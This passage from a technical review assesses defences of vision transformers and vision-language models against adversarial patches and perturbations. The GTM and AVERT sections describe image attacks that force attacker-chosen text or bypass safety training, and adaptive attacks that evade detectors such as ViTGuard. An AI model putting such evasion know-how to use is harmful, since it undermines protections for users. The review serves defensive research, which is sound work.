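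Ma and colleagues traced the problem to patches that attend too much to the class token in the middle layers. When they blocked this attention, the average length of the rogue tokens fell to 124 and their share of the class token's attention to 11.5%. Repairing an encoder this way before applying a distance score would reduce false alarms, but the repaired tokens would still be more than twice as long as their neighbours.

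### An attacker who keeps the score low

An attacker who knows the anomaly score can choose changes that barely raise it. Pathade's method for hiding text already works this way. It favours pixels whose values are rare in the image and which lie in textured areas, away from strong edges. Its neural version is trained partly to produce images that a hidden-message detector classifies as clean.

Pathade's detection figures suggest that this works, but they are hard to reconcile. A chi-square test, which compares the counts of pixel values with those expected in an unmodified image, found no significant deviation in 94.7% of the modified images. It therefore flagged 5.3% of them, barely more than the 5% of unmodified images that such a test flags by chance at the 0.05 level Pathade used. Yet Pathade also reports that chi-square analysis detects 34.7% of modified images. Both figures could be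 right if the second came from a different version of the test, but Pathade doesn't explain the difference. A looser threshold alone would not help, because a test that can't distinguish modified images from unmodified ones would flag both at about the same rate.

Two other standard tests for hidden data detected 41.2% and 38.9%. Even at these more favourable rates, about six in ten modified images go undetected. Pathade reports a false alarm rate of 3.2% for the statistical detector in the proposed defence. If its detection rate were 34.7% and one image in a thousand carried a hidden message, then among 100,000 images it would flag about 35 of the 100 modified ones and 3,200 clean ones. This might be tolerable if flagging only slightly reduced attention, but it would be harder to justify if flagged images were rejected.

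### Removing patches and comparing reconstructions

The encoder can also use the same anomaly score at inference, without retraining. Subtracting γsⱼ from every attention score that patch j receives multiplies the patch's weight by e^(−γsⱼ) before the softmax normalises each row. In the 196-patch example, subtracting 3 from an attention score of 5 cuts the patch's share from 43% to under 4%. An attacker who can raise the attention score by another 3 restores the original share. Removing the patch prevents this but also discards its image content.

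*STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) picks out tokens whose statistics differ from the rest and applies random transformations to them. It transforms at least enough tokens to cover half of the attacker's patch. With ViT Base and DINOv2, accuracy under four patch attacks was within 2 to 3% of clean accuracy. All four attacks are older than the defence, so nobody designed them to keep the tokens' statistics ordinary.

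Sun and colleagues' detector, ViTGuard, compares an image with a reconstruction of itself instead of judging single patches. It hides a random half of the patches and fills them in with a masked autoencoder, a network trained on clean images to predict missing patches from visible ones. ViTGuard then runs the original and the reconstruction through the classifier and measures how far apart they are in the class token's attention to the patches, traced back through the layers, and in the class token's vectors. It rejects the image if either distance exceeds its threshold. Against adversarial-patch attacks, Sun and colleagues ran the autoencoder twice so that it replaced every patch of the image.

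This worked much better than pixel statistics. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attention distance had an AUC above 0.99 against both patch attacks. The class token's vector did worse on Tiny-ImageNet, reaching only 0.78 against Patch-Fool on the model with 16-pixel squares, while attention still reached 0.99. On CaiT, a transformer in which the class token enters only in the last layers, attention reached 0.69 and the vector 0.90, so what counts as unusual attention evidently depends on the architecture.

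Sun and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack designed to keep both distances small. This added goal weakened the attack, which fooled the undefended classifier on 55.8% of CIFAR-100 images and 42.4% of Tiny-ImageNet images. With ViTGuard set to reject 1% of clean images, the attack still succeeded on 24.3% and 11.6% of images. With ViTGuard set to reject 5%, the rates were 6.7% and 5.6%. Sun and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks fail to compromise ViTGuard. That seems generous at the 1% setting, where over two fifths of the attacks that had fooled the undefended classifier on CIFAR-100 escaped detection. The autoencoder takes 2.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.2 for the classifier.

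### Masking the tokens that matter most

Two defences from 2026 leave the encoder unchanged and act inside the vision-language model. They target attacks in which small changes to an image make the model produce text the attacker chose.

In *Localization then Neutralization*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) first tested which parts of an attacked image the attack depends on. They replaced a short run of image tokens with zeros, measured how often the attack still worked, and repeated this along the whole sequence. Zeroing most positions made little difference, but zeroing a few narrow intervals lowered the success rate considerably. An attack can therefore depend on a small number of tokens even when it changes every pixel.

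Their defence, Gradient Token Masking (GTM), looks for these tokens in four steps. The encoder turns the image into tokens e₁ to eₙ. A forward pass through the language model gives h₁, its last hidden state before it produces the first word of the answer. A backward pass gives each image token the score

sⱼ = ‖∇ₑⱼ ‖h₁‖‖

which measures how strongly a small change in token j would change the length of h₁. GTM then sets the top 5% of tokens to zero and lets the model answer. The score measures influence, not oddness. An entirely ordinary token can score high because the answer depends on it.

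A simpler score, based on the probability of the first word, fails when the attacker's text begins with the word the model would have produced anyway. That word's probability is then close to 1, so the gradient is close to zero and carries almost no information about the attack. Zhang and colleagues prove that their score ranks the tokens as the attacker's full loss would, up to small errors. The proof depends mainly on the assumption that h₁ would have to move in nearly its own direction to change the rest of the answer. In practice the gain is modest. When the first words matched, 24.55% of attacks survived GTM, against 30.91% with the simpler score. When they differed, 0.91% survived with either score.

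For attacks fitted to a single question, GTM lowered the success rate from 90.5% to zero on Qwen2-VL, from 99.1% to 1.6% on Phi-3-Vision and from 99.6% to 1.3% on LLaVA-1.5. But when the attacker altered both the text and the image to get past the model's safety training, up to 24.55% of attacks still worked. GTM raised the average answering time from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds, and Zhang and colleagues found almost no loss on MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions about images. They leave adaptive attackers to future work, so it is unknown how well GTM works if an attacker spreads the influence over more than 5% of the tokens.

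A second team's results contradict the claim of virtually no loss. In *AVERT*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran the published GTM code on thirteen benchmarks and found that the models kept between 80% and 95% of their original performance. On MM-Vet, Qwen2-VL fell from 62.4 to 53.7. The worst losses were on web pages full of text, where its score fell from 60.7 to 36.8. GTM masks 5% of the tokens in every image, attacked or not, and on a page of text each of those tokens may contain words that appear nowhere else. These results support the worry about text and small objects, although GTM doesn't use an anomaly score.

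### AVERT

Nguyen and colleagues remove directions in the values instead of whole tokens. They do this because, as explained earlier for dense perturbations, attention weights do not weaken a shift that all the values share. A penalty on those weights would therefore not counter such a shift. To test how much attacks rely on it, they used successful attacks for which they had the clean original. Removing the average shift of the image tokens' values stopped 90% of the attacks fitted to one question and 54% of those meant to work for any question. Removing a random direction stopped 8%.

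A real defender doesn't have the clean original, so AVERT compares the image with typical ones. For every head in the language model, Nguyen and colleagues recorded the average output μ̄ over 273 clean images, and a matrix B that describes how strongly clean images excite each direction. For a new image with average output μ(x), the first direction to remove is

w = B⁻¹(μ(x) − μ̄)

The factor B⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which clean images already have high energy, so the directions that stand out are those with the largest ratio of the new image's energy to the clean energy. For example, if clean outputs have an average squared size of 1 along a direction and the new image's outputs have 25, the ratio is 25. AVERT removes 16 to 64 of the 128 directions in each head, depending on the model, and on LLaVA it removes half.

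Doing this to every image would damage ordinary answers, so AVERT first lets the model answer normally and then applies two tests:

- It removes the anomalous directions and checks how much less likely the answer becomes. An answer forced by the attacker usually becomes far less likely.
- It replaces the user's question with unrelated ones, such as a simple sum. An answer that remains likely did not depend on the question.

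If either test flags an answer, the model answers again without the anomalous directions. Otherwise, it keeps the original answer. On the development data, the tests flagged 99.5% of successful attacks and 5.2% of clean answers.

Nguyen and colleagues compared AVERT with GTM on four kinds of attack, all made without knowledge of either defence. "Performance kept" is the average performance across the thirteen benchmarks, relative to the undefended model.

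| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, GTM | Performance kept, GTM | Attack success, AVERT | Performance kept, AVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 86.1% | 1.8% | 90.4% | 0.6% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.1% | 0.6% | 91.2% | 0.2% | 98.0% |
| LLaVA | 90.1% | 0.1% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 96.2% |
| InternVL2.5 | 87.8% | 0.1% | 95.4% | 0.3% | 98.5% |

GTM and AVERT stop nearly the same share of attacks, and AVERT's main advantage is that it preserves more of the models' performance. A low attack success rate means little by itself. CARE, another defence in the comparison, removes a fixed set of directions from every input and stopped every attack, but the models kept only 5% to 56% of their performance. The gap in protection between GTM and AVERT was wider on the newer Qwen3-VL, where one family of attacks succeeded 95.2% of the time without a defence, 10.8% with GTM and 1.7%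 with AVERT.

AVERT takes 2.13 times as long per input as the undefended model. Long answers trigger its tests more often, so performance drops mainly on open-ended questions, but Qwen2.5-VL's score on a text-recognition benchmark still fell from 86.1 to 76.8. Even when AVERT stops the attacker's text, the user may not get the right answer. Users got the right answer for 59.5% to 70.4% of attacked inputs, and in some of the failures the model described a dog or a surfboard that wasn't in the picture.

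The adaptive tests, on Qwen2-VL with a perturbation budget of 16/255, are less reassuring. The attacker optimised images to force a chosen answer even after AVERT removed the anomalous directions. These attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases with images meant for any question and 22.9% with images made for a single question. Without AVERT, the same images succeeded in 84.4% and 75.0% of cases.

Nguyen and colleagues then had the attacker try to evade the two tests as well. The images meant for any question all failed, even on the undefended model. The researchers interpret this as a dilemma for the attacker, because an image strong enough to force an answer can also be detected. But an attack that fails without any defence may just be a poor attack, and a longer or better optimisation might do more. The images made for a single question also suggest a weak attack, since only eight of 48 worked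 on the undefended model. Seven worked against AVERT, but with so few cases, the true success rate against it could plausibly be between 7% and 27%.

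## Spreading attention over more of the image

An attacker can evade any anomaly score by keeping a sticker statistically ordinary. Another approach is to limit how much attention each patch can receive, regardless of its content. This leaves no score to evade, but the limit also applies to harmless patches that contain the information the model needs.

### Raising the softmax temperature

The simplest way to even out attention is to divide every attention score by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax:

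aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zᵢₖ/T)

In the 196-patch example, setting T = 2 reduces a score of 8 to 4, which cuts the patch's weight from 94% to 22%. The same setting cuts a weight of 43% to 6%.

*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* proposed smoothing attention as a defence against adversarial patches. A single 16 by 16 pixel adversarial patch fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 30.6% for a ResNet50 trained with the same recipe. The rate was 31.4% for MLP-Mixer, which also divides the image into squares but combines them without attention. This suggests that DeiT's weakness comes from attention rather than from the division into squares. Gu, Tresp and Qin found that smoothing at several temperatures made DeiT more robust to such patches and rarely reduced accuracy on unaltered images. It barely helped Swin, a transformer that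 restricts attention to local windows and already resists adversarial patches about as well as a convolutional network.

They justify smoothing with an inequality stating that a token's update under attack stays closer to its clean value with smoothed attention than without. This holds if the sticker receives nearly all the attention, as they assume, but not in general. Suppose a token gives two patches weights of 90% and 10%, and an attack shifts them to 80% and 20%. Smoothing with T = 2 changes the attacked weights to 67% and 33%, which is further from the original. Even without an attack, smoothing would change the original weights to 75% and 25%.

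A higher temperature also doesn't stop an attacker who can keep raising the score. In the 196-patch example, a score of 16 brings the patch's attention back to 94%. Smoothing also moves the patch from the flat top of the softmax curve to its steep middle, so increasing a score of 8 by 1 raises its attention by 10 percentage points instead of 4. If the developer sets the temperature before training, the network can cancel it by learning query vectors that are twice as long.

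### Token overfocusing

Temperature acts on each token's attention separately. Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, studied the attention of all tokens together by plotting maps with a row for each attending token and a column for each token attended to. In the middle and deep layers, the maps showed a few bright vertical lines because nearly all tokens attended to the same few patches. They called this token overfocusing. When they added Gaussian noise to the image, the lines often moved to entirely different patches.

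Their attention diversification loss penalises rows that resemble each other. It compares rows by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two rows point in the same direction and 0 if they have no patch in common. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, however, so hundreds of tiny weights can make very different rows look alike. Suppose each of two tokens gives 10% of its attention to its own favourite patch and spreads the rest evenly over the other 195. Their rows have a cosine similarity of 0.36 although their favourites differ. The loss therefore first sets small weights to zero:

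âᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ if Aᵢⱼ ≥ τ/N, otherwise 0

With τ = 2 and N = 196, the threshold is about 1%. Only the two favourites survive it, and the similarity drops to 0. Comparing every pair of rows would take 19,110 comparisons per map, so the loss compares each row with the average row ā instead:

L_ADL = (1/N) Σᵢ (âᵢ · ā) / (‖âᵢ‖ ‖ā‖)

The training loss is the usual classification loss plus λ times the average of this quantity over all layers. L_ADL is 1 if all tokens attend to the same patch and 1/√196, or about 0.07, if each token attends only to itself. The loss can therefore be low even when each token focuses sharply on one patch, as long as the patches differ. Perfectly even attention is below the threshold everywhere, so the loss has no effect on it.

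The trained maps reflect this, since under the loss alone they developed a bright diagonal, meaning that tokens attended largely to themselves. This should help against stickers, because a patch's effect is amplified when all tokens copy it. But the loss hardly constrains the class token, which is only one of many rows in the map, even though it is often the row that matters most to the classifier.

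The other half of the method, token-aware average pooling, averages each token with others nearby before attention begins, so that attending to one token means attending to a small area. For each token, a small predictor computes how to mix K = 4 versions of it: the original and three averages over neighbours at increasing spacings. The wider spacings cover a larger area without averaging more tokens. Averaging nine tokens would reduce a one-patch sticker's contribution to a ninth, but would also put some of the sticker into each neighbouring token.

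On FAN-B-Hybrid, a transformer designed to withstand corruptions, adapting the pooling area to each token raised ImageNet accuracy from 83.9% to 84.3%, while a fixed average over 5 by 5 tokens reduced it to 82.7%. The adaptive version increased computation from 11.7 to 11.8 billion operations per image. Adding a learned 3 by 3 convolution instead took 17.3 billion operations and gave less protection against corruptions.

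In the table below, corruption error covers 15 kinds of image damage, and lower is better. ImageNet-A contains unmodified photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions.

| FAN-B-Hybrid | ImageNet accuracy | Corruption error | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 83.9% | 46.1 | 39.6% | 52.7% |
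| Pooling only | 84.3% | 44.9 | 41.0% | 53.9% |
| Diversification loss only | 84.0% | 44.4 | 41.4% | 54.2% |
| Both | 84.3% | 43.7 | 42.3% | 54.6% |

The loss alone lowered the corruption error by 1.7 and the pooling alone by 1.2. Together they lowered it by 2.4, so their benefits partly overlap. The pooling accounted for nearly all of the gain in clean accuracy. On three transformers, DeiT, Swin and RVT, the combination lowered the corruption error by 1.9 to 2.5 and raised clean accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 points.

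Most of the improvement is against noise. The error under Gaussian noise fell from 40.1 to 33.9, while the error under defocus blur barely changed (51.6 to 51.3) and the error under elastic distortion rose slightly. Most of the improvement may not require changing the attention. The same three researchers had earlier trained FAN-B-Hybrid to be less sensitive to corrupted patches, which gave a corruption error of 44.5, almost the same as with the diversification loss.

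Guo and colleagues also show that the new attention maps change much less when they add noise to an image. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a token that attends mainly to itself has a stable attention map whatever happens to the image. The accuracies are a better test, but they were measured on corrupted and unusual images, not on attacks, so they give little indication of how well the model would resist PGD or a sticker. The method also requires training the model from scratch, which took 300 passes through ImageNet in these experiments, so it isn't a quick fix for an encoder already in use.

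### Capping the columns

The diversification loss only discourages tokens from crowding onto one patch, while doubly stochastic attention prevents it. In an ordinary attention map, each row adds up to 1, but a column can add up to anything between 0 and 196. Doubly stochastic attention makes each column add up to 1 as well. Every patch then receives 0.5% of each token's attention on average, so a sticker covering four patches gets about 2% of all the attention in the map.

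To obtain such a map, Sinkhorn's algorithm divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeats. Suppose two tokens give two patches these weights:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token A | 90% | 10% |
| Token B | 60% | 40% |

Patch 1 initially receives a total of 150% attention from the two tokens, and patch 2 receives 50%. The algorithm converges to 71% on patch 1 and 29% on patch 2 for token A, and the reverse for token B. Token B now attends mostly to patch 2, although it originally attended more to patch 1. This shift is useful if patch 1 shows a sticker, but harmful if it shows the object.

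A map whose rows and columns all add up to 1 also can't amplify a change in the values, since its norm is exactly 1. However, the cap applies to the total attention from all tokens, so the class token can still give a sticker all of its attention if the other tokens give it none. Developers stop the algorithm after a fixed number of rounds, so the sums are only approximately 1.

Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Attention Matters*, trained small seven-layer transformers with five kinds of attention and tested them on foggy images. They concluded that doubly stochastic attention was the most robust, but they based this mainly on relative accuracy, the share of its clean accuracy that a model keeps. The absolute figures are less favourable:

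| Dataset | Attention | Clean | Fog in test images only | Fog in training and test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 88.6% | 67.0% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Doubly stochastic | 88.0% | 67.2% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 65% | 33.5% | 52% |
| CIFAR-100 | Doubly stochastic | 59.2% | 29% | 48.5% |
| Imagenette | Softmax | 77% | 63% | 73% |
| Imagenette | Doubly stochastic | 75.3% | 63.5% | 75.2% |

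On CIFAR-100, ordinary attention was better in every condition. When only the test images were foggy, as when a model meets unexpected image damage, doubly stochastic attention gained at most half a point. Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences this small may be chance. They started with Gaussian noise but switched to fog because the five kinds of attention performed almost the same under noise. They did not attack any of the models, so they did not test the column cap against stickers, its most plausible use.

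### A hard cap, tested with stickers

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, ran attacks on semantic segmentation models, which assign a class, such as road or sky, to every pixel. They placed a 150 by 150 pixel patch in the lower right corner of the image to try to make the model replace each class with a specific wrong one. They measured the attack's success by mean intersection over union, the average overlap between the model's output and the attacker's target.

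The overlap was 9.6% for PoolFormer, which combines tokens by averaging neighbours, 40.4% for a convolutional network with an added global attention layer, and 79.2% for a segmentation model built on DeiT. These models differ in other ways too, but the pattern is consistent with global attention spreading the sticker's influence across the whole image.

The defence squeezes the scores into a fixed range before the softmax. If c is the largest weight allowed, each score A becomes

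A′ = ½ · (A/(1 + |A|) + 1) · ln((N − 1) · c/(1 − c))

The fraction A/(1 + |A|) lies between −1 and 1, so A′ lies between 0 and the logarithm. A patch's weight can't exceed c, even if that patch has the highest possible score and all the others have the lowest. Yuan and colleagues used c = 0.3.

In practice, the limit is much lower than 30%. In the 196-patch example, where the other patches score 0, a score of 8 now gives a patch a weight of 3.5% instead of 94%, and even an infinite score would give it only 4.5%. To reach 30%, the attacker must also push the other scores far below zero. But the cap applies to each patch separately, so four attacked patches with the highest possible score could together take 64% of the attention if all the others had the lowest.

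The full defence also drops half of the attention weights at random, during both training and use, but most of the improvement comes from the cap. On SegFormer, another segmentation transformer, the cap alone cut the overlap with the attacker's target from 49.3% to 34.1%, and adding the random dropping lowered it only to 33.7%. The score on clean images stayed at about 48%.

Yuan and colleagues also tested temperature smoothing, which provides an independent check of that method. In the table, "clean" is the overlap with the correct labels on unmodified images, and "attacked" is the overlap with the attacker's target, so a lower "attacked" score is better.

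| Model | Clean, standard | Clean, temperature | Clean, cap and dropping | Attacked, standard | Attacked, temperature | Attacked, cap and dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 with global attention | 42.1% | 41.9% | 42.0% | 40.4% | 32.0% | 14.6% |
| Segmenter (ViT) | 49.7% | 44.8% | 49.1% | 70.4% | 57.0% | 53.8% |
| UPerNet (DeiT) | 45.4% | 44.1% | 44.7% | 79.2% | 75.1% | 51.7% |

Temperature smoothing lowered Segmenter's score on clean images by nearly five points, so the claim that it rarely reduces accuracy does not hold for segmentation. The cap reduced clean-image scores less and gave better protection on all three models.

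Under attack, the refined model mostly produces a segmentation that differs from the attacker's target but is still wrong. SegFormer labels 82.1% of pixels correctly on clean images, but only 7.6% under attack without a defence. The cap and random dropping raised this to 13.9%, while temperature smoothing lowered it to 3.2%.

Two of the attacks, which Yuan and colleagues designed to manipulate the attention map directly, reached overlaps of 30.8% and 31.2% against the defended SegFormer, while ordinary PGD reached 37.5% and AutoAttack 39.1%. An adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one exploits the defence poorly. The squeeze may be part of the reason, because at a score of 8 the slope of A/(1 + |A|) is only 1/81, so very little gradient gets back to the pixels. The reported robustness might shrink if an attacker replaced the squeeze with a steeper function when computing gradients.

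Even so, the cap compares well with adversarial training on this task. In a test on street scenes with a smaller patch designed only to spoil the output, SegFormer's overlap with the correct labels was 23.6% without a defence and 32.7% with the cap and random dropping. An adversarial training method gave 32.9% but took about three times as long to train. Adding the cap and random dropping to adversarial training gave 33.5%.

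### Wide attention and dense perturbations

*PatchGuard* claims that the more tokens each token attends to, the harder the network is to attack, which seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Yuan and colleagues are concerned with how far a sticker's influence can reach, whereas *PatchGuard* is concerned with how evenly attention is spread. Perfectly even attention has the greatest possible reach, but it gives each patch only 0.5% of the weight. *PatchGuard* also deals with a different kind of attack, using dense perturbations rather than stickers.

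The theoretical argument is weak. It starts from the change an attacker wants in a layer's output and works backwards to the input change needed to produce it. Because the attention map S turns inputs into outputs, working backwards involves its pseudo-inverse S⁺, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that may not have one. A larger top eigenvalue of S⁺ is supposed to mean that the attacker needs a larger input change. If each token attends only to itself, this eigenvalue is 1, the smallest possible, which supposedly makes narrow attention the easiest to attack. But for perfectly even attention, S is its own pseudo-inverse and the top eigenvalue is also 1, so the eigenvalue does not distinguish the widest attention from the narrowest. The eigenvalue also appears only in an upper limit on the size of the attacker's change, and raising an upper limit does not force the change to be larger.

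The experiments are more persuasive. The task is to detect defects in products and tumours in brain scans. The training penalty for one image is

R = 1 / Σ Aᵢⱼ, summed over all weights that are at most 1/N

and over all heads of the last layer. It falls as the small weights grow, and since each row adds up to 1, they can grow only at the expense of the large ones. For a single row, R is 1 if attention is even and about 16 if one patch holds 94%.

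Both versions compared below had adversarial training, so the difference comes from the penalty. The attack was 1,000-step PGD at 8/255, and the figures are AUCs in percent.

| Dataset | Clean, no penalty | Clean, with penalty | Attacked, no penalty | Attacked, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD (industrial products) | 89.3 | 88.1 | 60.7 | 71.1 |
| VisA (industrial products) | 90.1 | 88.5 | 62.9 | 74.3 |
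| BTAD (industrial products) | 88.6 | 85.3 | 74.3 | 82.1 |
| BraTS2021 (brain scans) | 95.2 | 94.3 | 72.0 | 81.0 |

Gains of 8 to 11 points are large for a loss of 1 to 3, and they are the best evidence so far that spreading attention helps against dense attacks. Gradient masking probably doesn't explain the gains, because AutoAttack lowered the MVTec figure with the penalty only slightly, to 70.8. The experiment can't show whether the penalty would have any effect without adversarial training, or for a classifier with a thousand classes. Adversarial training by itself also increased the spread of attention, which suggests that the penalty strengthens an effect the training already had.

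*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* offers sounder theory, though it answers a narrower question. If a layer's entropy is guaranteed to stay high, an attack can move its attention map only a limited distance. But an ordinary layer has almost no such guarantee, because the known lower bound on its entropy shrinks exponentially as the product of the query and key matrices grows, and training makes that product much larger. High learning rates enlarge it further, and in tests with ViT Base on Imagenette they produced more concentrated attention that was easier to shift.

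The result is about attention maps as explanations of a model's decision. A stable map does not guarantee a stable prediction, because an attack can still change the prediction through the value vectors. A map that can't change is useless as an explanation, since it is the same for every image.

### When sharp attention is right

Suppose a token's update should carry information about a digit printed in one patch. If that patch has an attention weight of 94%, it supplies almost all of the update. At T = 2 it supplies 22%, and the other 195 patches supply the rest. Later layers can learn to amplify the weakened signal, but they would amplify a sticker's signal just as easily.

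Sharp attention can itself be a defence. When Gu, Tresp and Qin damaged 96 of the 196 patches with severe but natural corruptions, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4% of the images it had got right before, compared with 18.2% for ResNet50. DeiT-small's attention had moved away from the damaged patches, which would have received 49% of the weight if attention had been perfectly even.

The penalties also do harm when they are too strong, because the network then loses information it needs on both clean and attacked images. Multiplying the penalty in *PatchGuard* by five reduced the clean AUC on MVTec from 88.1 to 80.1 and the attacked AUC from 71.1 to 64.1. Guo and colleagues found that raising λ from 1 to 10 considerably reduced accuracy on corrupted images.

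Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, try to remove unwanted concentration and keep the useful kind. An ordinary attention score depends on the length of the query, the length of the key and the angle between them. A long key can collect attention from many queries at once, or "steal attention globally". QUEST rescales every key to length 1 and leaves the queries alone:

score = q · k/‖k‖ = ‖q‖ cos θ

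where θ is the angle between query and key. A token with a long query can still focus sharply, and one with a short query spreads its attention, but no key can raise its scores just by being longer.

Letting each token set its own attention sharpness appears to matter. A ViT-Tiny trained on ImageNet reached 72.6% accuracy with standard attention and 73.4% with QUEST. Three variants that rescale both queries and keys, which prevents tokens from setting their own sharpness, reached 71.6% to 72.5%.

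In one of the researchers' examples, a photograph of several macaws, the standard model's decision depended on a few of the birds. When noise covered those, it misclassified the picture even though other macaws remained visible. The QUEST model's decision depended more evenly on the birds, and it still recognised them. In a small artificial task, the researchers planted an easy but unreliable clue in about half of the training examples. Standard attention often relied on the clue, and the keys of the tokens that carried it grew longer during training. QUEST learned the correct rule in 58% of runs across a wide range of training settings.

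The results against attacks are modest. Govindarajan and colleagues tested ViT-Tiny with dense perturbations:

| Attention | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.5% | 54.2% | 43.7% | 26.6% |
| QUEST | 73.3% | 56.9% | 45.3% | 27.3% |

QUEST's advantage shrinks from 2.7 points under FGSM to 1.6 under PGD and 0.7 under AutoAttack. Since QUEST is already 0.8 points better on clean images, it gives no extra protection against AutoAttack, the strongest attack. The attacks must also have been mild, because a standard model without adversarial training rarely keeps a quarter of its accuracy under AutoAttack.

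QUEST adds almost no computation, and Base and Large models trained with it without trouble, whereas standard attention crashed under the same recipe. However, it blocks only one of the ways a sticker can capture attention. If a query has a length of 8, a key that points in the same direction still scores 8, and if the other patches score 0, that key takes 94% of the attention. Because the queries in many heads cluster together, one such key could attract nearly all of them.

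## Replacing the weighted average with one that resists outliers

Even when part of a token's attention goes to a sticker, the layer can still limit the sticker's contribution by how it combines the values. A weighted average is a poor choice when one of the values may be extreme.

A token's update z = Σ aⱼvⱼ is the vector that minimises

Σ aⱼ‖vⱼ − z‖²

because the derivative, 2Σ aⱼ(z − vⱼ), is zero exactly there when the weights add up to 1. The square gives outliers their power, since a value ten times as far away adds a hundred times as much to the sum.

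The equally weighted mean of nine 1s and one 100 is 10.9, although nine of the ten values are 1. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the values. Minimising the sum of plain distances instead gives the median, which is 1. The Huber loss is a compromise between the two. For a distance r, it equals r²/2 up to a threshold δ and δ(r − δ/2) beyond it, so every value farther away than δ pulls on the estimate with the same force. With δ = 1 and an estimate z, the nine 1s pull with a total force of 9(z − 1) and the outlier pulls with a force of 1. These balance at z = 1 + 1/9, or about 1.11. Moving the outlier from 100 to 1,000 raises the mean to 100.9 but doesn't change the median or the Huber estimate.

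### Attention as regression

Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, start from a statistical reading of attention. Each key is a position, and its value is a measurement taken there. A query is a new position, and the layer estimates the measurement at that position by averaging the known ones, with nearby keys counting for more:

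f(q) = Σ vⱼK(q − kⱼ) / Σ K(q − kⱼ), where K(u) = exp(−‖u‖²/2σ²)

Since ‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − 2q·k, the factor containing ‖q‖² cancels between the numerator and denominator of the weighted average. If all keys have the same length, the factor containing ‖k‖² cancels too. This leaves weights proportional to exp(q·k/σ²), which match ordinary softmax attention when σ² = √d.

The denominator measures how densely the keys lie around the query by adding up bell-shaped bumps, one centred on each key. The numerator comes from the joint density of keys and values, estimated in the same way. An average of bumps also solves a least-squares problem, with distances between functions instead of numbers, so Han and colleagues can replace the square with the Huber loss. Bump j then gets a weight ωⱼ that depends on its distance rⱼ from the estimated density. The weight is proportional to 1 when rⱼ is below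 a threshold a, and to a/rⱼ when it is above.

The density depends on the weights and the weights depend on the density, so the algorithm updates them in turn. One round turned out to be enough. The layer's output is then

h = Σ vⱼω′ⱼK(q − kⱼ) / Σ ωⱼK(q − kⱼ)

where ωⱼ comes from the keys alone and ω′ⱼ from the keys and values together. The two sets differ, so the weights on the values no longer add up to exactly 1.

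The Huber version gives only limited protection against a sticker. If each bump has a height of 1, no two bumps are more than √2 apart in this space of functions. With a = 0.2, the setting for images, an outlier's weight therefore never falls below 0.2/√2, or 14%, of an ordinary key's. In the 196-patch example, applying that factor to a patch with a score of 8 cuts its share of the attention from 94% to 68%. An attacker can restore the original share by raising the score by 2. The Hampel loss, by contrast, can reduce a distant key's weight to zero.

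The projected variant can also remove an outlier completely. It multiplies the ordinary density estimate by a factor β, then finds the closest density whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose nine keys coincide and a tenth is far away, so the ordinary estimate gives the cluster a weight of 0.9 and the stray key 0.1. With β = 1.4, scaling changes these weights to 1.26 and 0.14, and the projection then changes them to 1 and 0. With β = 1.2, the stray key would keep a weight of 0.02. Choosing β amounts to assuming that a share 1 − 1/β of the tokens are outliers, which is 29% for β = 1.4. This variant is slow because it has to solve an optimisation problem inside every attention layer.

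Median-of-means draws several random blocks of keys, computes each block's average K(q − kⱼ), and runs ordinary attention on only the block with the median average. As long as most blocks are clean, a few corrupted keys can't move the median far.

Keeping most blocks clean limits their size, though. A theorem that Han and colleagues prove for a related version requires more than twice as many blocks as outliers. Four attacked patches would need at least nine blocks, and if these didn't overlap, each query would attend to only about 22 of the 196 patches. The language experiments used much larger blocks, each 80% of the sequence length and sampled from the sequence with replacement. A block sampled that way from 196 patches would contain at least one of the four attacked patches 96% of the time.

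### Results on ImageNet

Han and colleagues trained ViT-Tiny, a model with 5.7 million parameters, and attacked it on the whole ImageNet validation set with ε = 1/255. They ran PGD for 20 steps. The SPSA attack estimates gradients from the model's outputs, so it doesn't need to differentiate through the defence.

| Attention | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
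| Standard | 72.23% | 52.61% | 41.84% | 48.34% | 0.35 |
| Huber reweighting | 72.83% | 55.83% | 44.15% | 52.42% | 0.43 |
| Hampel reweighting | 72.94% | 55.92% | 44.23% | 52.48% | not given |
| Projected variant | 73.22% | 56.03% | 44.51% | 52.64% | 1.45 |
| Median-of-means | 71.94% | 55.76% | 43.78% | 49.38% | 0.37 |

The projected variant gains 2.7 points under PGD and takes about four times as long as standard attention, which was timed on DeiT. Huber reweighting achieves most of that gain and takes 23% longer than standard attention. Median-of-means takes 6% longer but loses a little clean accuracy. The Hampel loss can discard a key altogether, but this adds almost no benefit here, which is odd if outliers are the problem.

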